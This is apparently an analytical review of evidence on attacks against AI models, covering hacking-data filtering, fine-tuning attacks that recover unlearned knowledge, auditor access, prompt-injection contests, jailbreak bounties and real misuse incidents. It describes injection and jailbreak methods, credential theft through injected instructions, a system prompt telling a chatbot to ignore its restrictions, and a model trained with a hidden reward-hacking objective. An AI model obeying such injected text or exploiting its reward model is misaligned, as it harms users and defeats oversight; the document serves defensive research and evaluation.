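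The Chinese company Moonshot tried the same approach on hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the open-weight model in October 2026. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's own test, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

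*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which an agent must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The agent gets the source code and a short hint, and a task counts as solved if one of three attempts works. Moonshot traced the model's skill to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

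Comparisons between otherwise similar models with and without such a removal are rare, which makes this one valuable, but the effect was small. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, and the removal took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The three-attempt limit also matters. If attempts were independent, six attempts with the released model would solve

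1 − 0.19^2 ≈ 96%

of the tasks, more than the unfiltered model solved in three. The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others, but an attacker with a private copy can try as often as they like.

The 81% also applies only to the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone who downloads the weights can add hacking material back, and the experiment gives no upper bound on what they would achieve. Refusals were not much of a barrier in the previous model either. According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks when the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it.

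Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking because dangerous biological knowledge is largely made up of particular facts, which a developer can leave out. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming. Moonshot instead defends the release by pointing to what attackers can already get. It ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and Constantin reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. OpenAI made the same argument about added risk for gpt-oss, and the same objection about a series of small steps applies.

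### Using tampering to predict unknown prompt attacks

For a closed model, tampering results matter only if they are informative about prompt attacks. Che and colleagues tested whether they are, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had undergone unlearning, training meant to delete chosen knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions during training with each of eight unlearning methods and added one published model. They attacked every version in 11 ways, five through prompts and six by tampering.

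The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the knowledge that the models were meant to lose. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | What it does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | Redirects the internal states that the topic produces | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | Makes those states resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
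| PB&J | Blocks parts of the activations that the topic depends on | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on the topic | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the topic | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU + LAT | Adds training against attacks on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | Raises errors on the topic but not elsewhere | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |

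A tester with only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed the knowledge almost completely, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step of fine-tuning on biology papers that did not contain the hazardous material raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step on harmless text can't have taught the model the missing facts, so unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it. TAR resisted tampering, but both TAR and GradDiff left the models barely able to write fluently.

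Tampering also took little compute. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. By comparison, their gradient-based prompt searches ran the model thousands of times.

Fine-tuning gave cautious estimates of what prompts could achieve against nearly all these models, but such estimates can still rank models wrongly. Among the six methods that left models fluent, RMU resisted tampering best, but three others resisted prompts better. Six methods are too few to establish a pattern.

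Milder forms of tampering included deleting the least important weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text and altering activations. Across the 65 versions, the success of these attacks correlated more closely with the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then used the results of other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each model. With four attacks as predictors, allowing some of them to be tampering attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, apparently because prompt attacks resemble one another.

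Tampering results became less predictive as conditions moved further from the original experiment. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack that the researchers who built the defences couldn't see. Only the results of weight deletion and fine-tuning on unrelated text were still clearly related to that attack's success. When the institute's own biology questions replaced the original test, tampering results were not strongly predictive.

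Che and colleagues also tested nine models for jailbreaks, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to expect a clear correlation. Tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. However, fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, so it did not give a cautious estimate of what a prompt attacker could achieve over several turns.

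All these models derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, and versions saved from the same training run are not independent. The experiment is good evidence that tampering exposes knowledge that prompts miss, but much weaker evidence that a tester could use tampering to calculate the risk from prompts on a different model.

### How much access auditors should have

Outsiders can run such tests on a closed model only if the developer gives them access. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need this access because a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. The results also depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

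Casper and colleagues illustrate what internal access adds with an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but one who can see the activations could check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user has revealed being conservative or liberal. If it couldn't, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of harmless answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

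Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. They reason that querying the finished model can establish how it behaves, while inspecting its training data, training procedure or architecture can't, because any of these can produce many different models. They compare querying to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

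Some see practical advantages in testing a system only through queries. Queries expose fewer trade secrets and less personal data than fuller access does. An auditor can also apply the same test to differently built systems, repeat it easily, and try situations that haven't yet arisen. The more material an auditor receives, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system, which could harm the company or help an attacker who obtains the material.

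The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, for example to judge a developer's intentions or practices, and propose adding access according to the claim under test. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an audit is for. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. These audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. Selection rates are averages, so an auditor can estimate them well from enough applications.

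Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures and backdoors. Even an auditor who could sample realistic inputs at random would need about three million queries without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. The auditor might still miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

Cen and Alur also go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The developer could give auditors a different version from the one it gives customers, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

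Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors could run analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and laws could bind them to secrecy, as they bind financial auditors. The researchers think this could make auditors no more of a leak risk than the company's own employees. But remote access remains an unsolved engineering problem, because some information useful to auditors could let them reconstruct the weights.

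### Looking for a hidden objective

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic was a small test of both positions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers and sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers taught their model about such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. It then did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things the training had never rewarded.

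Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Only the three teams with more access found the objective.

This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only queries. The teams may also have differed in skill, and a better search using only queries might have succeeded.

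Every team that had the weights also had the training data, so the exercise can't show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams studied the model's internal activations, searched the data and probed its behaviour with prompts. Searching the data was unusually promising because the researchers had put texts about reward models' mistakes into it. The training data of a model that acquired an objective by accident might contain no such texts. The exercise therefore supports giving auditors more than query access, but it supports access to training data at least as much as access to weights.

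The result is also compatible with Cen and Alur's view that the claim being tested should determine what access the tester gets. The teams had to explain why a model behaved as it did, which is harder to establish from its answers than how often it behaves that way. The exercise also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it doesn't show how often auditors with full access would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

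## Competitions, bounties and government tests of deployed models

Companies and governments also test models that the public uses, by employing specialists or offering prizes to anyone who can break them. These tests differ in what the organisers tell the attackers, what the attackers see after each try, how long they have and what counts as success. Changing only how successes are counted can raise the reported success rate from about 3% to 100%.

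### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan held its first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the results. Participants could write one piece of outside content that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against agents based on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

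The organisers gave participants much more information than a real sender would have. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, including which tools it had used. They also knew what action the agent had to take, down to the details of the command, but not which model they were attacking. After each attempt they could read the agent's response, revise the text and try again before asking for a verdict.

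In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message.

Dziemian and colleagues calculated the success rate over all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The rate was 3.2% overall, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded.

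### Whether these rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less. Several other features of the contest favoured the attacker. The planted text always reached the agent, whereas a real email may go unread. The organisers asked companies that normally run filters in front of their models to switch those filters off. Most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning may offer some protection. When the researchers later re-ran successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

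The contest can't show how much the extra information helped, because every participant had it. Earlier experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the attack. Knowing the user's request helped the fixed attacks in WASP but made no difference to the automated searches on AgentDojo. The Arena also gave participants details such as the ID number of a particular email. Without that number, an attacker who wants the agent to hide the email might fail completely, while one who wants it to forward mail to an outside address might do almost as well.

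Other features lowered the rate, and the requirement to hide the attack had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on its final message:

16% × 53% ≈ 8.5%

For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed the second check. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it took the harmful action in about 2.1% of attempts, roughly four times the published rate. The higher rate is more relevant for attackers who don't care whether the user finds out afterwards, which may include someone stealing a file.

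The agent also had only one turn, so an attacker could not build up to a request over several messages. This limit may affect how models rank as well as how often they fail. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, found that closed models ranked differently in single-prompt tests than in tests with longer conversations.

The time limit probably had little effect on the success rate per attempt. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so more time would mainly have produced more attempts and more successes.

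Averaging over all attempts lowered the rate much more, because many attempts were experiments by people still finding out what worked. A real attacker can experiment elsewhere and send only the finished version. The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model. These attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, about five times each model's rate in the contest.

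The 8.5% is an average over good and bad attacks, so it is not a ceiling on what a well-prepared attacker could achieve with a single message. The label is reasonable only in the narrower sense that people of similar skill making similar attempts with less information would probably succeed less often.

### Why the 2025 competition reported nearly 100%

Gray Swan had held a larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers told participants which rule to make each agent break but hid the models' names. They could chat with an agent over several turns or plant text in the data it read, and they saw its responses immediately. Automated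 judges gave quick verdicts, and government experts could review appeals.

The paper concludes that attack success rates were close to 100%. Yet about 3.4% of attempts (62,000) succeeded, almost the same rate as in the Arena. Gray Swan reports rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models.

| What the rate counts | 2025 competition | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
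| The same rate for individual models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Selected attacks, one try | Broke 20% to 60% of scenarios | 2.5% to 53% of attacks worked |
| Selected attacks, 10 to 100 tries per scenario | Broke nearly all scenarios for most models | – |

The 3.4% and the 100% describe the same contest and differ only in what they count. The 2025 competition had 44 scenarios, and participants made an average of about 1,900 attempts per model in each, enough to break even a model that rarely fails. For the paper's other near-100% result, the researchers built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. That rate applies to an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks and can try many of them. In *Current State of AI Agent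 Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Zou reports both a 100% success rate and one violation every 25 chats.

The 2025 paper also gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat and 27.1% for planted text. These rates must have a different denominator from the 3.4% figure, perhaps because they count only submitted attacks or average over scenarios. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the two kinds of attack did not cover all the same goals. Even so, they don't support the idea that a chat user is always a stronger attacker than someone who can only plant text.

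The number of broken scenarios shows how widely a model's weaknesses are spread, which the success rate per attempt does not. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If every scenario had been equally difficult and had drawn equal effort, participants would have broken about 30 of them at that rate. They broke 13, so the model's weaknesses were concentrated in about a third of the scenarios. But Opus faced only about 320 attempts per scenario, far fewer than the average in the 2025 competition, so its 35% can't be compared directly with the earlier 100%.

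### What a crowd can find

CAISI values competitions because they can still find weaknesses in models that resist known attacks. The Arena's results support this. When the researchers re-ran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, so a laboratory that relied on those attacks to test Opus would have measured no risk.

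Crowds also find attacks that work in many settings. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, the results for several models might have looked better. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and successes, so the search for attacks was narrower than the number of sign-ups suggests.

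Each attack also received only one verdict, and many did not work when the researchers repeated them on the same model. This shouldn't bias the average rate much, but some scenarios may count as broken only because of a lucky try.

Re-running the attacks gives a rough idea of progress. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks came from the older one and none were designed for the newer one. But even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would have worked about 37% of the time, so most of the improvement is probably real.

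Gray Swan has since repeated the Arena with new scenarios. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report, published in November for the open-weight model Beam, also gives results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from its contests. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Its individual attempts to inject prompts or to obtain hacking help or general harmful content rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still break most of these scenarios. Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons.

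Reflection also tested Beam with a single injection that it did not adapt to the model. The injection worked in 3.1% of 949 cases, and in 0.3% with a short warning in the agent's instructions. Reflection cautions that this result doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The Shade results suggest the same, although they come from different scenarios and agent software.

### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

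The agent contests rewarded large numbers of successes. Anthropic instead offered a large prize for one difficult result, a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden requests. The jailbreak had to get past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's input and output against written rules about which content to allow.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. They knew the ten questions the system was supposed to block, and could win up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

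Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. This test had eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got the model to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A jailbreak rate per chat would make the public version look almost perfect, even though someone fully broke it within a week. Anthropic's measure fits the threat better, because a universal jailbreak is dangerous once one person has it and can share it. The two tests can't show whether opening the contest to the public changed the result, because Anthropic changed the classifiers and the questions at the same time.

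*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that 1,700 hours of testing, comprising 198,000 attempts, found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in the next generation of classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers resist the methods people tried, but weaker evidence that they resist automated ones. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

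### How long experts need

AISI's own specialists also look for universal jailbreaks and record how long it takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts a jailbreak only if the answers it extracts are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By that standard, the specialists had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

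The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, so the final success rate alone would not have shown that the later system was harder to break.

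These times come from one successful search per system, so luck may account for part of the difference. They also don't represent AI systems in general. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

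Later tests focused on hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

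OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol in both internal and external testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. These percentages come from a prepared set of attacks, whereas AISI's testers write new ones, so an expert wouldn't necessarily need five times as long to jailbreak Astra.

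Hours from different exercises aren't interchangeable either. If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would suggest that people find fewer than one per thousand hours. But AISI's specialists needed only about seven hours to succeed against the harder of their two systems. The systems and standards of success differed, but skill probably explains much of the gap. One specialist can be more effective than a hundred ordinary participants, so readers can learn little from a bounty's total hours unless they also know who spent them.

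### Prizes, volunteers and missing defences

Prizes affect who takes part and what they look for. The Arena paid an average of about $4.60 per successful attack, and the 2025 competition about $2.80. The 2025 organisers gave some prizes for the number of successes and for speed, which encourages people to reuse an easy attack rather than spend a week on a hard one. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to sell it or keep using it. A bounty that turns up no attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none exist if the prize is small compared with what an attack is worth elsewhere.

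Volunteers also face fewer obstacles than criminals. The organisers invite them to attack, so they needn't worry about prosecution or losing an account after hundreds of suspicious messages. Nobody knows how the best volunteers compare with a well-funded intelligence agency. A contest can be used to rank models under shared conditions, but not to estimate how many real attackers there are or how their skills are distributed.

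The defences tested also vary. The Arena measured models without the companies' filters, so its rates may be too high for products that have them. AISI tests complete systems, but it doesn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, and outsiders can't tell which layer of defence caused the delay. If a monitor that checks only for biological requests caused it, the extra hours would offer no protection against fraud.

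A public bounty under way in late 2026 comes closer to real conditions because participants attack agents in the software that customers use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a three-week contest sponsored by Reflection and other leading developers. Its results could show whether the complete products resist attacks that work on the models alone, especially if the organisers also run the same attacks with the products' additional defences switched off.

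## What real attackers have been seen to use

Contests show what invited volunteers can do, so evidence of the access that criminals and governments have used comes from incident records. These records cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Most of the documented attackers had an ordinary account or a stolen one.

### Ordinary accounts

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators had the same access as any other ChatGPT user. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents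 and scripts for audio recordings. They also used it to update their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve articles that they pitched to editors under the names of seven invented journalists.

Much of this work probably required no jailbreak, because polishing an article or drafting a progress report is harmless in itself and a model can't easily detect that the journalist doesn't exist. A benchmark of plainly harmful requests would miss this kind of misuse, however well it modelled the attacker's access. The harm varied. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to prompt official denials, while a separate campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), promoted a fake think tank to small audiences.

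When a model objected, some operators reworded the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories that cited anonymous sources. When Claude flagged the political weighting in a scheme for scoring radio staff, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scores.

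Hackers have used ordinary accounts too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Hackers used two-thirds of the accounts to develop malware, but only 6.5% to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. They misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on about 80% of the accounts.

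Attackers who used only the chat site, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, even though the scoring system gives extra points for the API and coding agents, which make it easier to automate an attack. The attackers' requests were a better guide to which of them were most dangerous than the interface they used. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

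*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers use language models mainly to work faster and rarely for novel attacks. The cases in Anthropic's September report mostly fit this description, but they include new discoveries. One group's automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month, and a lone hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. Both used publicly available Claude models.

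### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a hosted model, with the use billed to the customer's account. Someone who steals a key gets a developer's access, including the ability to write the system prompt, without opening an account. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media outlets. Members of a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. According to Anthropic, the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

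Stolen keys weaken the assumption, made in many estimates of risk from chat and API users, that a provider can limit an attacker's attempts by closing the account. The hacktivist rotated among several keys, so the malicious requests blended in with the owners' requests. If a provider blocks one key, the attacker can switch to another, and the owners pay for the computing.

Criminals also sell this access. Brokers supply stolen keys to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. Sellers of "uncensored" chatbots have also misled buyers about which model they were getting. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one service sold as WormGPT was xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions in its system prompt to ignore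 its restrictions.

Researchers have given little attention to dishonest resellers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 studies of hosted language models by the security goal at stake. Only 13.3% focused mainly on accountability, the service's availability and cost, or whether customers get the model they paid for. The paper defines six classes of attacker, one of which is a dishonest provider or reseller. It has no separate class for thieves, so a thief with a stolen key would count as an ordinary user who can only send queries. That describes the thief's technical access correctly but leaves out their main advantages, which are free computing and somebody else's identity.

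### Planted content

The clearest confirmed harm from planted instructions involves companies in the AI industry. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms. The group injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which revealed its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The group used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. It then repeated the method against about thirty AI companies in four days, with only small changes for each. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that connect customers to several models.

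These attackers resemble the one in AutoDojo, who learns only when an attack succeeds. They didn't need to read the testing system's reasoning, because they could see that an attack had worked when they received working keys. Reusing the method on thirty companies was in effect a transfer attack, though on whole systems rather than single models.

Attempts are far more common than confirmed harm. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with about 1.1 million pages that a detector had flagged or that contained telltale phrases. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed. Because all the pages were already suspicious, this percentage doesn't show how common injections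 are on the web. After further checks, the researchers built 32,187 test cases from the pages that passed and added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark.

The collection doesn't record who wrote the injections or whether they harmed anyone. Some could be jokes, security tests, or a site owner's attempt to influence AI readers. About 96% are explicit commands, which may mean that real attackers are crude or that detectors mostly catch crude attacks. In nearly a quarter of cases, the injection and the page are in different languages, usually an English command on a page in another language. Whoever wrote these injections had evidently not tailored them closely to the page.

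The researchers tried the injections on seven agents, using 1,024 tasks. They first ran each injection unchanged, then let language models revise it for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the results for five of the agents.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, when the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
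| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column covers goals such as altering a file or sending a message, rather than just changing the agent's answer. On GPT-5.5, adaptation raised the number of successful attacks from about five to 668. But the adapting attacker had 64 tries and a second model that analyzed why each one failed, and someone who posts text on a public page usually has neither. The first column is closer to what those attackers achieved without such help. Even an injection that works 2% of the time will divert about 20 of 1,000 similar agents that read it.

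In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an email injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider's email could make Copilot leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that the kind of attack facing the email assistant in the running example can work on a live product, but it is not evidence that criminals have used such an attack.

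### Downloaded, altered and leaked weights

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve hackers breaking into a developer's servers. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals or a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

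Attackers without a closed model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic found one illicit case of distillation involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and no other misuse of them among the operations in its September report.

The best-documented misuse of altered weights involves image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open models to make sexual images of children. For language models, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of criminals retraining a model to remove its refusals and then using it in an identified attack.

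Even attackers who use an open-weight model may not run it themselves. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) reports that Google found two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that generate commands and code while running. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model, but through an online service that could have cut it off. Open-source attack software also doesn't imply a downloaded model, since it can call a hosted model as easily as a private one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives the example of an autonomous attack on Thailand's finance ministry that used an open-source harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools.

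### Poisoned training data

There appears to be no confirmed public case of criminals or a state planting a backdoor in a leading language model by poisoning its training data. Researchers who tested whether outsiders could do this altered only their own copies of web datasets.

Propaganda may end up in training data even when no one is targeting AI. Anthropic reports that a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and designed them to rank highly in search engines. A developer or a retrieval system could collect those articles along with genuine news. That would not be a backdoor, and Anthropic doesn't say the agency intended it.

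### How the pattern compares with laboratory studies

| Access | Known use by criminals or states | What laboratory studies usually assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Common | The attacker makes plainly harmful requests, often with many tries |
| Stolen API key | Several campaigns | Rarely treated separately |
| Planted content | Many attempts, few confirmed cases of harm | The attacker often sees how the agent responds |
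| Altered weights | Confirmed for image generators, but not for language models | The attacker can retrain the model freely |
| Stolen weights of a leading closed model | No confirmed case found | The attacker already has the weights |
| Poisoned training data | No confirmed case found | The attacker's documents are already in the data |

Real attackers adapt when they get feedback, as laboratory studies assume. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified it until it was no longer detected. The group was attacking antivirus software rather than a model's safeguards, but it used the same method of repeated search that Nasr and colleagues used against published defences.

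In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources from up to July 2026 and identified 284 distinct attacks on AI agents. They recorded the access each attack requires and whether the evidence came from real incidents, a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or theory, but the paper gives totals by mechanism rather than by kind of evidence. These include 70 attacks that manipulate tools and their descriptions, 57 prompt injections, 51 supply-chain attacks such as malicious add-ons, and 19 backdoors. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what people have written about, not what happens in practice.

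The totals also depend on judgement. Two people coded the sources independently, and of the 367 attacks that at least one of them listed, only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed on whether a source contained evidence of an attack 89% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most sources contained such evidence. The researchers resolved the disagreements afterwards, but a different team might well have reached a total other than 284. Separating real incidents from sandbox tests is still useful, because success in a sandbox shows only that an attack is possible under the conditions the testers chose.

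### Why incident records mislead

The number of published cases depends on detection as well as on how often attackers use a method:

published cases = actual cases × share that somebody detects and publishes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals use hosted models and 1,000 use private copies. If investigators detect and publish 10% of the first group and 0.2% of the second, the record will contain 100 cases involving hosted models and two involving private copies. A reader would conclude that hosted models are 50 times as popular with criminals, even though both are equally popular.

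Providers can look for suspicious activity on their own accounts, but not on computers where someone runs a downloaded model. A fraudulent email usually carries no sign of which model wrote it. Providers also see only part of what their own users do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools, and the investigation in the Central African Republic began with an outside tip. Once an influence campaign has published its material elsewhere, Anthropic relies on others to learn what happened next.

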